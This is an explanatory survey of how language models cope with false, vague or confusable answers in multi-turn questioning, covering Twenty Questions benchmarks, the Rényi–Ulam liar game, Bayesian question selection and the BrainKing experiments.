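# How language models cope with misleading or confusable information during multi-turn questioning

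## What does it mean to mislead a model during multi-turn questioning?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are often used in conversation. A model may ask a patient about symptoms, or a user may ask a model a question and then express doubts about the answer. In both cases, the person may be vague, withhold information, say something false, or describe the wrong thing. To study how models cope, researchers set up conversations in which they know the truth and control what the model is told. A standard tool is Twenty Questions, a game in which one player thinks of something and another tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. *Reversing The Twenty Questions Game* (2023) describes a nineteenth-century rule book for the game that provided for umpires to settle disputes, and an animals-only computer version in a 1973 collection of BASIC programs.

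Suppose the target, the thing the questioner has to identify, is a tiger. The questioner knows only that it is one of five big cats: tiger, lion, leopard, jaguar or snow leopard. It asks whether the animal lives wild in Asia. The answerer, the party that knows the target, truthfully says yes, and the jaguar drops out. The questioner then asks whether the animal often climbs trees. For a tiger the answer is no, but the answerer says yes, which is true of a leopard. Out go the tiger, the lion and the snow leopard. The questioner guesses leopard and is wrong, although it reasoned soundly from what it heard. The two answers even agree with each other, because one animal fits both. (The tree question comes from BrainKing, a game that Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models have Problem-Solving Capability under Incomplete Information Scenarios?*, built around such mix-ups.)

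In the tiger game, the model under test asks the questions and the other party supplies the bad answer. In other experiments, the model answers a question first, and a user then disputes the answer or argues for a wrong one. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) first records the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. If the answer is right, three turns of misleading persuasion follow; if it is wrong, three turns of valid correction follow. The corrections matter because a model that never changed its answer would look perfect on the misleading turns alone.

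Having a model answer questions instead of asking them does not by itself mislead it. In the version of Twenty Questions that Badola, Simon and colleagues (2025) built for *Multi-Turn Puzzles*, the model picks the secret word, answers up to 20 questions about it, and loses only if it contradicts itself. Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro succeeded in 95.5% of these games, which gives some idea of how consistent a model can be when the questioner doesn't pressure it.

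### Kinds of misleading information

The table sets out seven kinds, each with an example in which the target is a tiger.

| Kind | What reaches the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vague answer | A reply that is not false but says little | Asked whether the animal is large, the answerer says "maybe" |
| Withheld answer | Nothing, or only part of a true fact that the answerer knows | Asked to describe the coat, the answerer mentions the orange and leaves out the stripes |
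| Fabricated answer | A false statement offered as fact | "It lays eggs" |
| Answer from a similar entity | A statement false of the target but true of something close to it | "It often climbs trees" |
| Irrelevant information | Text with no bearing on the question | A correct answer, followed by the zoo's opening hours |
| Answer corrected later | A false answer that the answerer then withdraws | "It lives in Africa", and a turn later, "that was a mistake" |
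| Pressure without evidence | Doubt or insistence that brings no new fact | The model says that a tiger is a cat, and the user keeps asking whether it is sure |

Published schemes classify these behaviours differently. *MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) tests models as doctors against simulated patients and sorts the patients' behaviour by its effect on the information. A patient who invents symptoms pollutes it, one who conceals them leaves a deficit, and one who rambles adds friction. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) simulates users who may be precise, vague, off-focus, contradictory, factually wrong, or unwilling to answer. The 16 categories in *MIMESIS* (2026), a project on simulated users, include a subtler form of withholding, in which the user has a decisive requirement in mind but never states it.

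Answers taken from a similar entity are fabricated answers that all point to the same wrong entity. False answers that all describe the leopard support one another, while falsehoods picked at random tend to conflict. An attentive questioner might notice, for example, that "it lays eggs" fits badly with an earlier "it is a mammal". The distinction is not sharp in practice, since the invented symptoms in MedDialBench can also point towards a particular wrong diagnosis. In one script, a patient with harmless inner-ear vertigo reports slurred speech and blurred vision, which suggest a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain.

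Irrelevant material should be treated separately from false material because models seem to handle the two differently. In *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025), switching on step-by-step reasoning raised a Qwen model's accuracy by around nine points when the added information was irrelevant, but by only two or three when it was misleading. Still, distractors can lower accuracy even when they contain nothing false. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), accuracy fell as distractors became more similar to the question, and the models spent more reasoning on them.

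The last two kinds in the table test what the model does with a conclusion it already holds. *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a program that answers the model's second query falsely and corrects itself on the next turn. The model then needs belief revision, which means dropping the conclusion and whatever depended on it while keeping the rest. Under pressure without evidence, the model should instead keep its conclusion. For example, *Certainty robustness* (2026) challenges the model with "Are you sure?", which doesn't claim that the answer is wrong. An answer flip is a change from a correct to an incorrect answer after such a follow-up.

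### Why several turns differ from one prompt

When a single prompt contains a false statement, the model has all its evidence at once. In a conversation, the false statement also affects which questions the model asks, and so what evidence it gets next. For example, a model trying to identify an animal has little reason to ask about stripes once it accepts a false claim that the animal climbs trees.

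*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) formalizes this by defining the remaining candidates after each turn as those that satisfy every constraint so far. One wrong constraint removes the target for good, so every later guess from that list must fail. A rejected guess proves that an error occurred but doesn't show where. The errors in the paper are misreadings of truthful answers rather than lies, but the same logic applies to both.

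A rejected guess can help show which earlier answer was false. In the tiger game, four candidates remain after the leopard is rejected. The tiger, lion and snow leopard are possible if the answer about trees was false, and the jaguar, a good climber, is possible if the answer about Asia was false. If exactly one answer is false, and all candidates and both answers were equally credible beforehand, Morosini and colleagues' counting rule gives a 3/4 chance that it is the answer about trees. One more question, about spots or stripes, is then worth asking. In their simulated games of Twenty Questions, starting over took about 64 further interactions on average, since new errors could occur along the way. Checking earlier steps one at a time, latest first, took about 14, and a policy based on which step was most likely to be wrong took about 10.

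It is less clear how often models recover in practice. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports that performance drops by an average of 39% when users reveal a task over several turns instead of stating it in full at the start. It also finds that once models go wrong, they do not recover. Such a failure can be hard to notice because, as *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out, later replies can follow quite consistently from an early mistake.

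The opening of a multi-turn exchange affects its outcome even when nearly all the answers are true. In *Re-Search*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models rediscover the core idea of a published paper by asking up to 100 yes-or-no questions. They took each model's best and worst game on a paper, cut both short, and had the same model continue each one to the end three more times. When they cut the games after 30 questions, those continued from the better opening were still ahead at question 100 on 73–79% of papers, depending on the model.

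By contrast, *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that models can often recover from a poor first question. In logic problems with two or three missing facts, games where the first question missed the needed facts but the next one hit ended with enough information nearly as often as games with a good first question. The gap was within five percentage points for 12 of 14 models. The two results are compatible. The models in this study chose from a fixed list of questions, and a wasted question uses up a turn but doesn't rule out the target. A false answer does rule it out, so the finding is only weak evidence that models would recover from one.

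In tests with Twenty Questions, the models' early questions eliminated most candidates, but their later ones often failed to separate closely related ones. An answer that is true of a leopard, but not of the similar animal the model is trying to identify, misleads the model at this later stage.

### The Entity-Deduction Arena

Measuring the harm from bad answers first requires a game with good ones. *The Entity-Deduction Arena* (Zhang, Lu and Jaitly, 2023) provides a familiar one. One model, the judge, knows the target and answers questions about it. The model under test asks the questions and has 20 turns to name the target. In the paper's sample game, the target is a tiger, and five truthful answers are enough to identify it: it is alive, is an animal, is not domestic, lives in the jungle and is a carnivore.

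The judge, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, receives the target and the current question but not the earlier conversation, because including it made the judge's answers less accurate. It may reply only "yes", "no" or "maybe" (for celebrities, "dunno" replaces "maybe"). The questioner wins when its text contains the target's exact name. A win scores 1 − 0.02 × max(turns − 5, 0) points and a loss scores 0, so a win on turn 15 scores 0.8.

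Good players roughly halve the set of candidates with each question. A prompt in *Game of Thought* (2026) explicitly asks for questions that split the candidates into yes and no groups differing in size by at most one. Weaker models in the Arena named individual objects too early, repeated themselves, or ignored answers they already had.

GPT-4, the best model in the 2023 version, identified 49% of the everyday things, compared with 24% for human players. The peer-reviewed version, *Probing the Multi-turn Planning Capabilities of LLMs via 20 Question Games* (Zhang, Lu and Jaitly, 2024), enlarged and rebuilt the set of targets, and GPT-4 identified 31%, so the score depended heavily on the list. These scores are now out of date, but researchers still use the format. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) trains a questioner on 20-turn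 games against a separate, unchanging answerer.

In one of the 2024 experiments, Zhang and colleagues let a different model take over for the final turn. GPT-4 scored 0.26 when it finished its own games, but only 0.08 when it finished games that Vicuna 7B, a much weaker model, had played up to that point. The questions already asked had largely determined the outcome. In another experiment, GPT-4 failed to identify a yoga mat in all five attempts. Each time it asked whether the object was made of plastic, was truthfully told yes, and from then on considered only typical plastic goods.

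The Arena's judge also gives some wrong or vague replies. Volunteers checked 300 of its replies for each set of targets and found about 3% of them wrong. If these errors are independent, a full 20-turn game has roughly a 46% chance of containing at least one. About a fifth of the replies about everyday things were "maybe".

### Clean condition, misleading condition and retained share

A failed game alone doesn't show that misleading answers caused the failure, because the model might have failed with honest answers too. Experimenters therefore need to run the same task under two conditions. In the clean condition, the answers are truthful and cooperative. Fan and colleagues define this condition as having explicit rules, a history with only relevant content, and faithful, noise-free replies. Ideally, the misleading condition changes only the answers. In MedDialBench, for instance, a patient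 who withholds facts is instructed to cooperate in every other respect.

The retained share is accuracy in the misleading condition divided by accuracy in the clean condition. The ratio is of little use without the two accuracies, as an invented example shows. Model A identifies 80% of targets in the clean condition and 60% in the misleading one, so it retains 60/80, or 75%. Model B drops from 40% to 32%, so it retains 80%, but A still finds nearly twice as many targets in the misleading condition. Someone choosing a model to use would want A, though a researcher studying resistance to false answers might learn more from B.

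The retained share can also exceed 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 diagnosed 77.6% of MedDialBench's 85 cases when patients were cooperative and 84.7% when they were vague, a retained share of 109%. The difference is six cases, which is too few to conclude that vagueness helps.

Some authors report the share of accuracy lost rather than the share retained. *The Facade of Truth* (2026), which presents models with fabricated evidence for false claims, reports relative accuracy drops of 43.8% to 82.5% in its hard setting after the third round of evidence, meaning the models retained between 17.5% and 56.2% of their original accuracy.

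## How well could an ideal questioner do when some answers are false?

When some answers are false, even a perfect questioner would need extra questions or, if it had none to spare, would end up less certain. A model can therefore lose accuracy under these conditions without having reasoned badly. Mathematicians worked out much of this effect before language models existed, by studying a version of Twenty Questions in which the answerer may lie.

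### The Rényi–Ulam game

Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam proposed the game independently. The answerer thinks of one of n possibilities. The questioner asks q yes-or-no questions, and the answerer may answer at most k of them falsely. The questioner knows k but not which answers are false, and it needs a strategy that always identifies the chosen possibility. In Ulam's original puzzle, n is a million and k is one.

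A counting argument shows how many questions the questioner needs at the very least. Suppose it has a strategy that always works. Take one target and decide in advance which of the q answers will be false. There is one way to have no false answers, there are q ways to have exactly one, and there are C(q,i) ways to have exactly i, where C(q,i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of q. Each of these choices produces a different sequence of yeses and noes. Up to the point where two choices first differ, the conversation is identical, and at that point one gives the true answer and the other gives the false one. So a single target can produce C(q,0) + C(q,1) + ... + C(q,k) sequences. Two targets can never produce the same sequence, because the questioner couldn't tell which of them to name. All n targets together therefore need n times that many sequences, and only 2^q exist:

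n × (C(q,0) + C(q,1) + ... + C(q,k)) ≤ 2^q

With a million numbers and one possible lie, 24 questions are too few because they would require 25 million different answer sequences, and only 2^24, or about 16.8 million, exist. With 25 questions, the 26 million sequences required are fewer than the 2^25, or about 33.6 million, that exist.

Twenty-five questions are also enough. *A Simple Solution to Ulam's Liar Game with One Lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2007) gives a strategy that starts with 20 questions asking for the binary digits of the number. One number then fits every answer, and up to 20 others fit all but one. The next question asks whether the target is in a group containing the number that fits every answer and 11 of the others. If the answer is no, those 11 now contradict two answers and drop out. At most ten candidates are left, and each contradicts exactly one answer, so the lie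 has already been told and the last four answers must be true. Four true answers can separate up to 16 candidates. If the answer is yes, the numbers outside the group drop out instead, and the questioner splits the group again in a similar way.

Without lies, 20 questions would be enough, so protecting against one lie takes five more. Asking each of the 20 questions three times and taking the majority answer would require 40 more.

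Passing the counting test doesn't guarantee that a strategy exists. In the tiger game with five big cats and one possible lie, five questions pass the test (5 × 6 = 30, which is less than 2^5 = 32), but Osthus and Watkinson's exact values show that six are needed. Five candidates don't split evenly, so one of the two replies to the first question always leaves too many possibilities for the other four questions. This shortfall matters less in larger games. *The Rényi-Ulam Pathological Liar Game with a Fixed Number of Lies* (Ellis, Ponomarenko and Yan, 2004) cites Joel Spencer's result that, for any fixed number of lies and large enough q, the number of candidates the questioner can handle is within a constant of the limit.

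The limits for 20 questions are as follows.

| False answers allowed | Answer sequences per target | Most candidates the questioner can be sure to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,048,576 |
| 1 | 21 | 49,932 |
| 2 | 211 | at most 4,969 |
| 3 | 1,351 | at most 776 |
| 4 | 6,196 | at most 169 |

These limits apply to what a questioner can guarantee in the worst case, and a lucky guess can beat them. For example, a questioner with twice as many candidates as it can handle could ignore a random half of them and still win about half its games. The answerer may also give fewer false answers than the rules allow. The Entity-Deduction Arena's judge has a 3% error rate. If its errors are independent, about 98% of 20-question games would contain two or fewer false answers, so a questioner prepared for two would rarely face more.

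*Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (Potash, 2026) tested models on a game in which the questioner sees N opening paragraphs from Wikipedia and has exactly log₂ N questions to find the target, with none to spare. For 1,024 paragraphs, that is ten questions. The same model also answers the questions, seeing only the target. It is supposed to answer truthfully, but a single wrong answer eliminates the target. For the best five of the six models, the share of games won was close to 0.928 raised to the number of questions, or about 86% with four paragraphs and 47% with 1,024. Wrong answers caused roughly half of all losses, and most of the others came from questions that failed to separate the target from another paragraph.

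A few extra questions could prevent many of the losses caused by wrong answers. Ten questions are enough to find one paragraph among 1,024 if every answer is true, and by the Rényi–Ulam count, 14 are enough if at most one is false. If each answer were right 96% of the time, a rate invented for illustration, all ten answers would be right in 66% of games, while 14 answers would contain at most one error in 89%.

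The rules can also limit the share of false answers rather than their number. *The entropy of lies* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2018) reviews earlier results showing that the questioner can then be sure of success only if the share is below one third. Random errors are much easier to handle than lies the answerer chooses. If each answer is wrong with probability p, a good questioner needs roughly log₂ n / (1 − h(p)) questions to succeed with high probability, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the questioner's uncertainty, in bits, about whether a given answer is false. For a million candidates, this is about 25 questions at a 3% error rate and 38 at 10%.

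### When some targets are likelier than others

The limits above treat all candidates alike, but people who think of an animal choose a dog more often than an okapi. Dagan and colleagues therefore study a game in which both players know the probability μ(x) of each target x. With up to k lies, the best strategy needs on average about

H(μ) + k × H₂(μ)

questions, leaving out smaller terms. H(μ) is the entropy, the average of log₂(1/μ(x)) over the targets. It is roughly the number of questions needed when all answers are true, and it is low when a few targets are very likely. H₂(μ) is the average of log₂ log₂(1/μ(x)), and it is the price of each lie. Finding target x takes about log₂(1/μ(x)) questions, and a lie could be at any of those positions. By the end, the questioner has in effect learned the position as well as the target, and the logarithm of the number of positions is the amount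 of information this takes.

For example, suppose 16 common animals share half the probability equally and 65,536 rare ones share the other half. The entropy is 11 bits, and each lie adds about 3.2 questions. If all the animals were equally likely, the figures would be 16 and 4. Knowing what people tend to choose therefore shortens the search and slightly reduces the number of questions each lie adds.

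Dagan and colleagues' strategy also shows how a questioner can notice a lie. Suppose the questioner is searching for a number by repeatedly halving a range, and the answerer falsely says that the target is in the upper half. From then on, every truthful answer is "lower". Ten such answers in a row would have a probability of about one in a thousand if the earlier answer had been true. The questioner watches for runs like this and, after finding one, asks the suspect question 2k + 1 times, takes the majority answer and resumes from there.

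### Weighing answers instead of eliminating candidates

A questioner that doesn't know the maximum number of lies can instead assume an error rate and apply Bayes' rule. It gives each candidate a probability. After each answer, it multiplies that probability by the chance of hearing the answer if the candidate were the target, then rescales the results so they sum to one. With an assumed error rate of 10%, it multiplies the probabilities of candidates that fit the answer by 0.9 and those of the others by 0.1.

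Suppose the target is a tiger, and the tiger, leopard and lion start out equally likely. The first answer is false and the next two are true.

| Question and answer | Tiger | Leopard | Lion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any question | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Does it often climb trees? Yes (false) | 9% | 82% | 9% |
| Does it have spots? No (true) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Does it have stripes? Yes (true) | 82% | 9% | 9% |

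The false answer cuts the tiger's probability to 9% but doesn't eliminate it, and two true answers make it the most likely candidate. A questioner that strictly eliminates candidates keeps only the leopard after the first answer. The second answer rules out the leopard, and the questioner can't recover the tiger unless it rechecks the earlier answers.

If all candidates start out equally likely and every answer has the same chance of being wrong, below one half, then the candidates' ranking depends only on how many answers each one contradicts, not on the exact error rate. The assumed rate still affects how confident the questioner is, and so when it should stop asking. At an assumed rate of 10%, each extra contradiction makes a candidate nine times less likely, and at 1%, 99 times less likely. At 0%, a single contradiction eliminates a candidate.

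Weighing the answers also changes which question is best. *Collaborative 20 Questions for Target Localization* (2013) describes a result by Jedynak that applies when errors are equally common among yeses and noes. The best question for reducing the remaining entropy is then the one that splits the probability in half, rather than the number of candidates. After the false answer in the table, it is therefore better to ask about spots than stripes, because asking about spots tests the leopard, which has most of the probability.

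*How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?* (Gui and Shen, 2026) analyses a program that accepts answers one at a time, skips any question that those answers already settle, and never goes back. Suppose the target is an octopus and the program asks whether it is a cat, a mammal and a vertebrate. If the first answer is a false "yes, a cat", the program infers the other two facts and makes three errors. If it asks about vertebrates first and gets a truthful "no", it never needs to ask about cats. Over random orders, the false answer takes effect only when the cat question comes first, which happens one time in three, so it causes one error on average. This average holds for simple rules of this kind, but under some rules with several conditions, a single wrong answer causes many more errors. A method that collects all three answers and looks for the consistent set closest to them corrects the error,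 since the two true answers outvote the false one. The analysis assumes that errors are independent.

### Why answers from a similar entity are harder

Answers about a similar entity break that assumption. Suppose the answerer describes a leopard throughout: it often climbs trees, it has spots, and it has no stripes. The same update with a 10% error rate now gives the leopard 98.6%, the lion 1.2% and the tiger 0.1%. The tiger, which is the target, comes last because lions also have no stripes, while all three answers are false for tigers. The calculation is correct if errors are independent, in which case three false answers in a row would happen once in a thousand games. But these answers share a cause, so the second and third add far less evidence than the calculation assumes.

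A small share of false answers can do this. Suppose the correct answer is a tiger, 17 of 20 questions have the same answer for a tiger and a leopard, and two of the other three answers given describe the leopard. Only 10% of the answers are false, but the questioner considers the leopard nine times as likely as the tiger. If each answer had an independent 10% chance of being false, two or more of those three would be false in only 2.8% of games. *Resolution Limits for the Noisy Non-Adaptive 20 Questions Problem* (2020) distinguishes noise that depends on the question from noise that doesn't. Confusion with a leopard is the first kind, because it causes errors only on questions where the two animals differ.

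The Rényi–Ulam strategy allows for this because it assumes that all the lies may favour the same rival. If only the tiger and the leopard are left and up to k answers may be false, the questioner needs 2k + 1 questions that separate them, or five for two lies. A questioner that expects mix-ups should therefore ask several different questions about the closest pair of candidates, since an answerer that has the wrong animal in mind will probably repeat its mistake if asked the same question again.

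The questioner could also model the mix-up directly, for instance by assuming that 40% of the answers describe a similar animal. After two answers that fit only the leopard and one that fits only the tiger, it would favour the leopard by 1.5 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, and would have good reason to keep asking. But if half of the answers describe each animal, no number of questions will identify the right one, because the pattern of answers would be the same whichever animal it was. Chen and colleagues' BrainKing, which takes its false answers from a similar entity, therefore poses a harder problem than a game with the same number of random errors.

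### Choosing questions by expected information gain

Language models add a practical difficulty, because in an open game nobody gives them a list of candidates or a table of correct answers. Several methods have the model produce both and then choose the question with the highest expected information gain. This is the average amount by which the answer will reduce the entropy of the target. The approach comes from Bayesian experimental design, a statistical theory of which experiment to run next. An equivalent formula is easier to use:

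expected information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer once the target is known

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game of guessing a famous person. Asking whether the person was born in Antarctica gains almost nothing, because the answer is no for every candidate. Asking whether the person is European scores 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80 bits, because it splits the candidates well and has a clear answer for most of them. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal over death metal scores only 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01 bits. The answer is hard to predict, and knowing who the person is would make it only slightly easier.

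False answers increase the second term. If 10% of answers are wrong, even a question that splits the candidates perfectly gains only 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, so finding one candidate among a million takes about 38 questions instead of 20. No yes-or-no question can gain more than one bit. Gao and colleagues prove this limit for questions that depend on earlier answers, and it holds when the answers are noisy.

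Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, assume that all answers are true. The second term is then zero, and the best yes-or-no question splits the remaining candidates in half. In their animal game, the model lists 20 animals that fit the answers so far, proposes five questions and asks the one that splits the list most evenly. This worked better than having the model pick a question directly, though the advantage was much smaller for GPT-4o-mini than for the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. Kobalczyk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may answer incorrectly or not know the answer, which their method leaves out for simplicity.

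BED-LLM keeps the second term, so it allows for ambiguous answers. The model proposes candidates and rejects any that would have made an earlier answer too unlikely. The method treats the remaining candidates as equally likely. With 100 animals as targets, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 45% with ordinary prompting to 93% with BED-LLM. For everyday things, it rose from 34% to 64%. The answerer, either another copy of the model or a different model, knew the target and was supposed to answer truthfully.

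Much of this improvement comes from the check against earlier answers. Without it, GPT-4o identified only 25% of the animals, because its candidates often contradicted those answers. Huang and colleagues describe a similar problem in their case studies of Twenty Questions, where models asked sensible questions but lost track of what the answers implied.

This check would also make BED-LLM vulnerable to a lie. The reimplementation in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* rejects a candidate when the model gives an observed answer a probability below 0.2. A tiger would probably fail this test after a false "yes" about climbing trees, then fail again on every later turn because the false answer stays in the history. Lowering the probability of such candidates instead of rejecting them, as in the three-cat table, would fix this in principle. It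 might also bring back some of the inconsistent candidates that the check removes, and Choudhury and colleagues' experiments with truthful answers can't show which effect would be larger.

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2026) also developed methods for asking informative questions, in a cooperative version of the game Battleship. One player sees the whole board and must answer yes or no based on it, so this answerer is also meant to be truthful. On the guessing game Guess Who?, the methods raised accuracy by 28 to 42 percentage points.

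### Training models to ask informative questions

BED-LLM is slow because it generates and tests candidates on every turn. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* moves this work into training. Its method, ASIG, rewards a model for asking questions with high expected information gain and for guessing the target within the next few turns. Training more than doubled the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and games ran 25 to 36 times faster than with BED-LLM. The success rate of the 14-billion-parameter version rose much less, by 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants. ASIG assumes that answers are truthful, and its reward calculation discards any candidate that conflicts with an answer.

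Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, train the reasoning a model writes before each question. Their method, AR-BED, calculates the rewards from a fixed list of 200 animals. It weights each animal by a running product of the probabilities that GPT-5 assigns to the answers so far, so an unlikely answer lowers an animal's weight, much as in the three-cat example. However, the program drops animals whose weight becomes very low. The probabilities reflect how ambiguous a question is, not how likely the answerer is to lie, and none of the experiments includes a lying answerer.

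The trained model, a small version of Google's Gemma 4, took 39 seconds per game compared with 2,376 for BED-LLM, and found the target more often in most categories. After training on a medical version of Twenty Questions, it also did better as a doctor questioning a simulated patient. Accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.7% on 95 skin conditions and from 84.8% to 90.2% on 92 cases from other specialties. These gains are four and five cases, so they are weak evidence that the skill carries over.

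Both training papers also tested BED-LLM on other models and found less benefit than Choudhury and colleagues did. Kriz and colleagues saw only modest gains, and in the ASIG experiments BED-LLM made the 14-billion-parameter model worse at identifying animals. The method relies on the model to supply both the candidates and their likely answers, so it may help little if the model gets these wrong.

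### Game of Thought

Methods based on information gain usually aim to do well on average, so an unusual target may take much longer to find. *Game of Thought* tries to shorten the longest searches by treating questioning as a contest in which an opponent picks the target that will take the longest to identify. The opponent can only choose the target, not lie about it, and the method also assumes that the model answering the questions makes no mistakes.

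The questioner can defend itself by being unpredictable. In one of the paper's examples, the possible targets are Oppenheimer, Alan Turing and *A Beautiful Mind*, and each of three questions singles out a different one. If the questioner always starts with the same question, the opponent can pick a target that takes two questions to identify. If it picks its first question at random, it has a one in three chance of finishing after one question, so it needs 5/3 questions on average, whichever target the opponent picks.

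In larger games, a language model proposes three questions at each turn and sorts the remaining candidates by their answers, repeating this until it has looked three questions ahead. A standard game-solving program then assigns each question a probability so that no choice of target makes the search unnecessarily long, and the questioner uses these probabilities to pick a question at random.

With GPT-4.1 and 100 possible diseases, the slowest disease to identify took an average of 12.2 questions over ten games. The slowest took 13 with Uncertainty of Thoughts, a similar search that assumes all targets are equally likely, and 16.8 when the model chose its own questions. The advantage was larger when the experimenters multiplied the number of questions by each disease's severity, from 1 to 10, so that delays in finding serious diseases counted for more. The worst result was then 78, compared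 with 110 for Uncertainty of Thoughts.

An ideal questioner would need only seven questions to tell 100 diseases apart if every answer were true, and 11 by the Rényi–Ulam count if one answer could be false. Game of Thought needed 12.2 questions with GPT-4.1 and 10.5 with Qwen 2.5 72B when every answer was true. Much of the excess over seven arises because the ideal questioner can ask whether the disease is on an arbitrary list of 50, while a doctor has to ask about symptoms, which rarely divide the possibilities so evenly. Models that ask natural questions therefore already use about as many as an ideal questioner would need to handle one false answer, but the extra questions don't protect them against one.

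## What happens when a similar entity supplies some of the answers?

The main experiment on this question is BrainKing, the guessing game that Chen and colleagues built around mix-ups like confusing a tiger with a leopard. They tested 11 models from 2022 and 2023, including OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's LLaMA 2. Newer models have long superseded all 11, so the scores don't show what current models can do. But they show how the harm grew with the number of false answers, and how it compared with the harm from a poor starting hint.

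### How BrainKing works

Chen and colleagues started with a public list of 78,890 Twenty Questions targets. They had GPT-3.5 rate how common each one is and kept the 10,000 it rated most common. GPT-3.5 also listed categories for each target, from narrow to broad, and named the entity most similar to it. For a dog, the categories were household pets, terrestrial mammals and mammals, and the similar entity was a wolf.

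The model under test gets one category as a hint and asks up to 20 yes-or-no questions, which GPT-4 answers. There are three modes:

- Easy mode gives the narrowest category, and the answers are meant to be true.
- Medium mode gives the second category, again with true answers.
- Hard mode gives the narrowest category, but two of the answers are false and come from the similar entity.

Easy and hard mode start from the same hint, so easy mode serves as the clean condition for hard mode. The match isn't perfect, because the hard-mode prompt also contains a warning that the answerer will confuse the item with another in the same field, so some answers may be wrong, especially those to more detailed questions. The warning doesn't include the number of false answers.

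In one published game, the target is a guitar and the similar entity is a violin. GPT-4, as questioner, asks whether the instrument has strings and gets a truthful yes. The next two answers it gets are false: that people typically play the instrument with a bow, and that it is not larger than a violin. The answers so far favour a violin, but GPT-4 keeps asking and is later told that the instrument is common in rock music and has frets. It guesses guitar on question 10.

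The answer about frets was true because the answerer had already used up its two false answers. Someone who had a violin in mind would have said no. In the published hard-mode games of GPT-4, Claude 2, BLOOM-176B and LLaMA2-70B, both false answers came within the first four questions. A model that kept asking would therefore get reliable answers after that, which makes these games easier than ones where the mix-up lasts.

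### Accuracy with two, three and four false answers

The table gives the percentage of targets that each model identified. The retained share compares results in hard mode, which includes two false answers, to results in easy mode. The last column comes from a separate test with true answers and a much broader hint.

| Model | Easy mode | Two false answers | Retained share | Three false answers | Four false answers | Broadest hint, true answers |
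|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.9 | 78.8 | 95% | 68.4 | 62.5 | 51.2 |
| Claude 2 | 85.4 | 68.3 | 80% | 61.0 | 58.3 | 48.8 |
| BLOOM-176B | 76.5 | 65.5 | 86% | 58.4 | 53.5 | 43.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.8 | 63.7 | 81% | 55.2 | 45.7 | 42.1 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 68.4 | 55.7 | 81% | 46.6 | 40.5 | 40.7 |
| Falcon-180B | 55.0 | 51.0 | 93% | 37.2 | 31.5 | 38.8 |
| Vicuna-33B | 57.6 | 47.8 | 83% | 32.3 | 26.7 | 32.4 |
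| LLaMA2-7B | 37.2 | 24.8 | 67% | 13.8 | 7.2 | 14.7 |
| Vicuna-7B | 32.2 | 17.4 | 54% | 8.0 | 3.3 | 13.2 |
| Falcon-7B | 26.6 | 12.5 | 47% | 10.9 | 7.1 | 9.8 |
| BLOOM-7B | 43.3 | 12.3 | 28% | 9.5 | 3.6 | 11.5 |

With two false answers, the four small models (about 7 billion parameters each) retained between 28% and 67% of their accuracy, while the other seven retained at least 80%. Falcon-180B retained a larger share of its accuracy than Claude 2, but Claude 2 still found more targets because its initial accuracy was much higher.

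GPT-4 lost only 4.1 points to the first two false answers, then 10.4 to the third. The limit on questions may be part of the reason, since GPT-4's average game grew from 5.6 questions in easy mode to 15.8 with two false answers, which left little room to deal with another. But the limit can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 2's games were about as long (16.1 questions) and it lost more to the first two false answers (17.1 points) than to the third (7.3).

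Chen and colleagues give no margins of error and don't state how many games each model played. This matters most for GPT-4's small loss in hard mode. A drop of 4.1 points would be a little over twice its standard error with 1,000 games in each mode, but could easily be chance with 100.

### A broad hint cost the strongest models more than two false answers

When GPT-4 got the second category instead of the first, its accuracy fell only slightly, from 82.9% to 81.2%. With the broadest hint, it fell to 51.2%, a loss of 31.7 points. Two false answers lowered accuracy by 4.1 points, and four lowered it by 20.4. Claude 2's accuracy also fell more with the broadest hint than with four false answers.

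The difference was small for the weakest models. BLOOM-7B fell to 12.3% with two false answers and to 11.5% with the broadest hint. Falcon-180B did worse with three or four false answers than with the broadest hint.

A broad hint is harder to use partly because it adds other kinds of things the target could be. The second category for a guitar is "music related things". In its medium-mode game, Vicuna-33B asked about songs, albums, bands and festivals before establishing, on question 13, that the target was an instrument. An ideal questioner would still have found the target, since 14 truthful answers can separate all 10,000 targets even without a hint. No answers in these games were false, so GPT-4's failure in almost half of them reflects how it searched.

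A narrow hint also protects against some mix-ups. When the target is a dog, the hint that it is a household pet rules out the wolf. The hint that the target is a musical instrument doesn't help distinguish a guitar from a violin. The study doesn't report how often the hint ruled out the similar entity, and it didn't test false answers together with the broadest hint. A model facing both might lose much more than the table shows.

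### Did the models backtrack?

A model can lose a game even after detecting that something is wrong. To check for this, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 read each game and judge whether the questioner followed the misleading direction to the end or returned to the right path.

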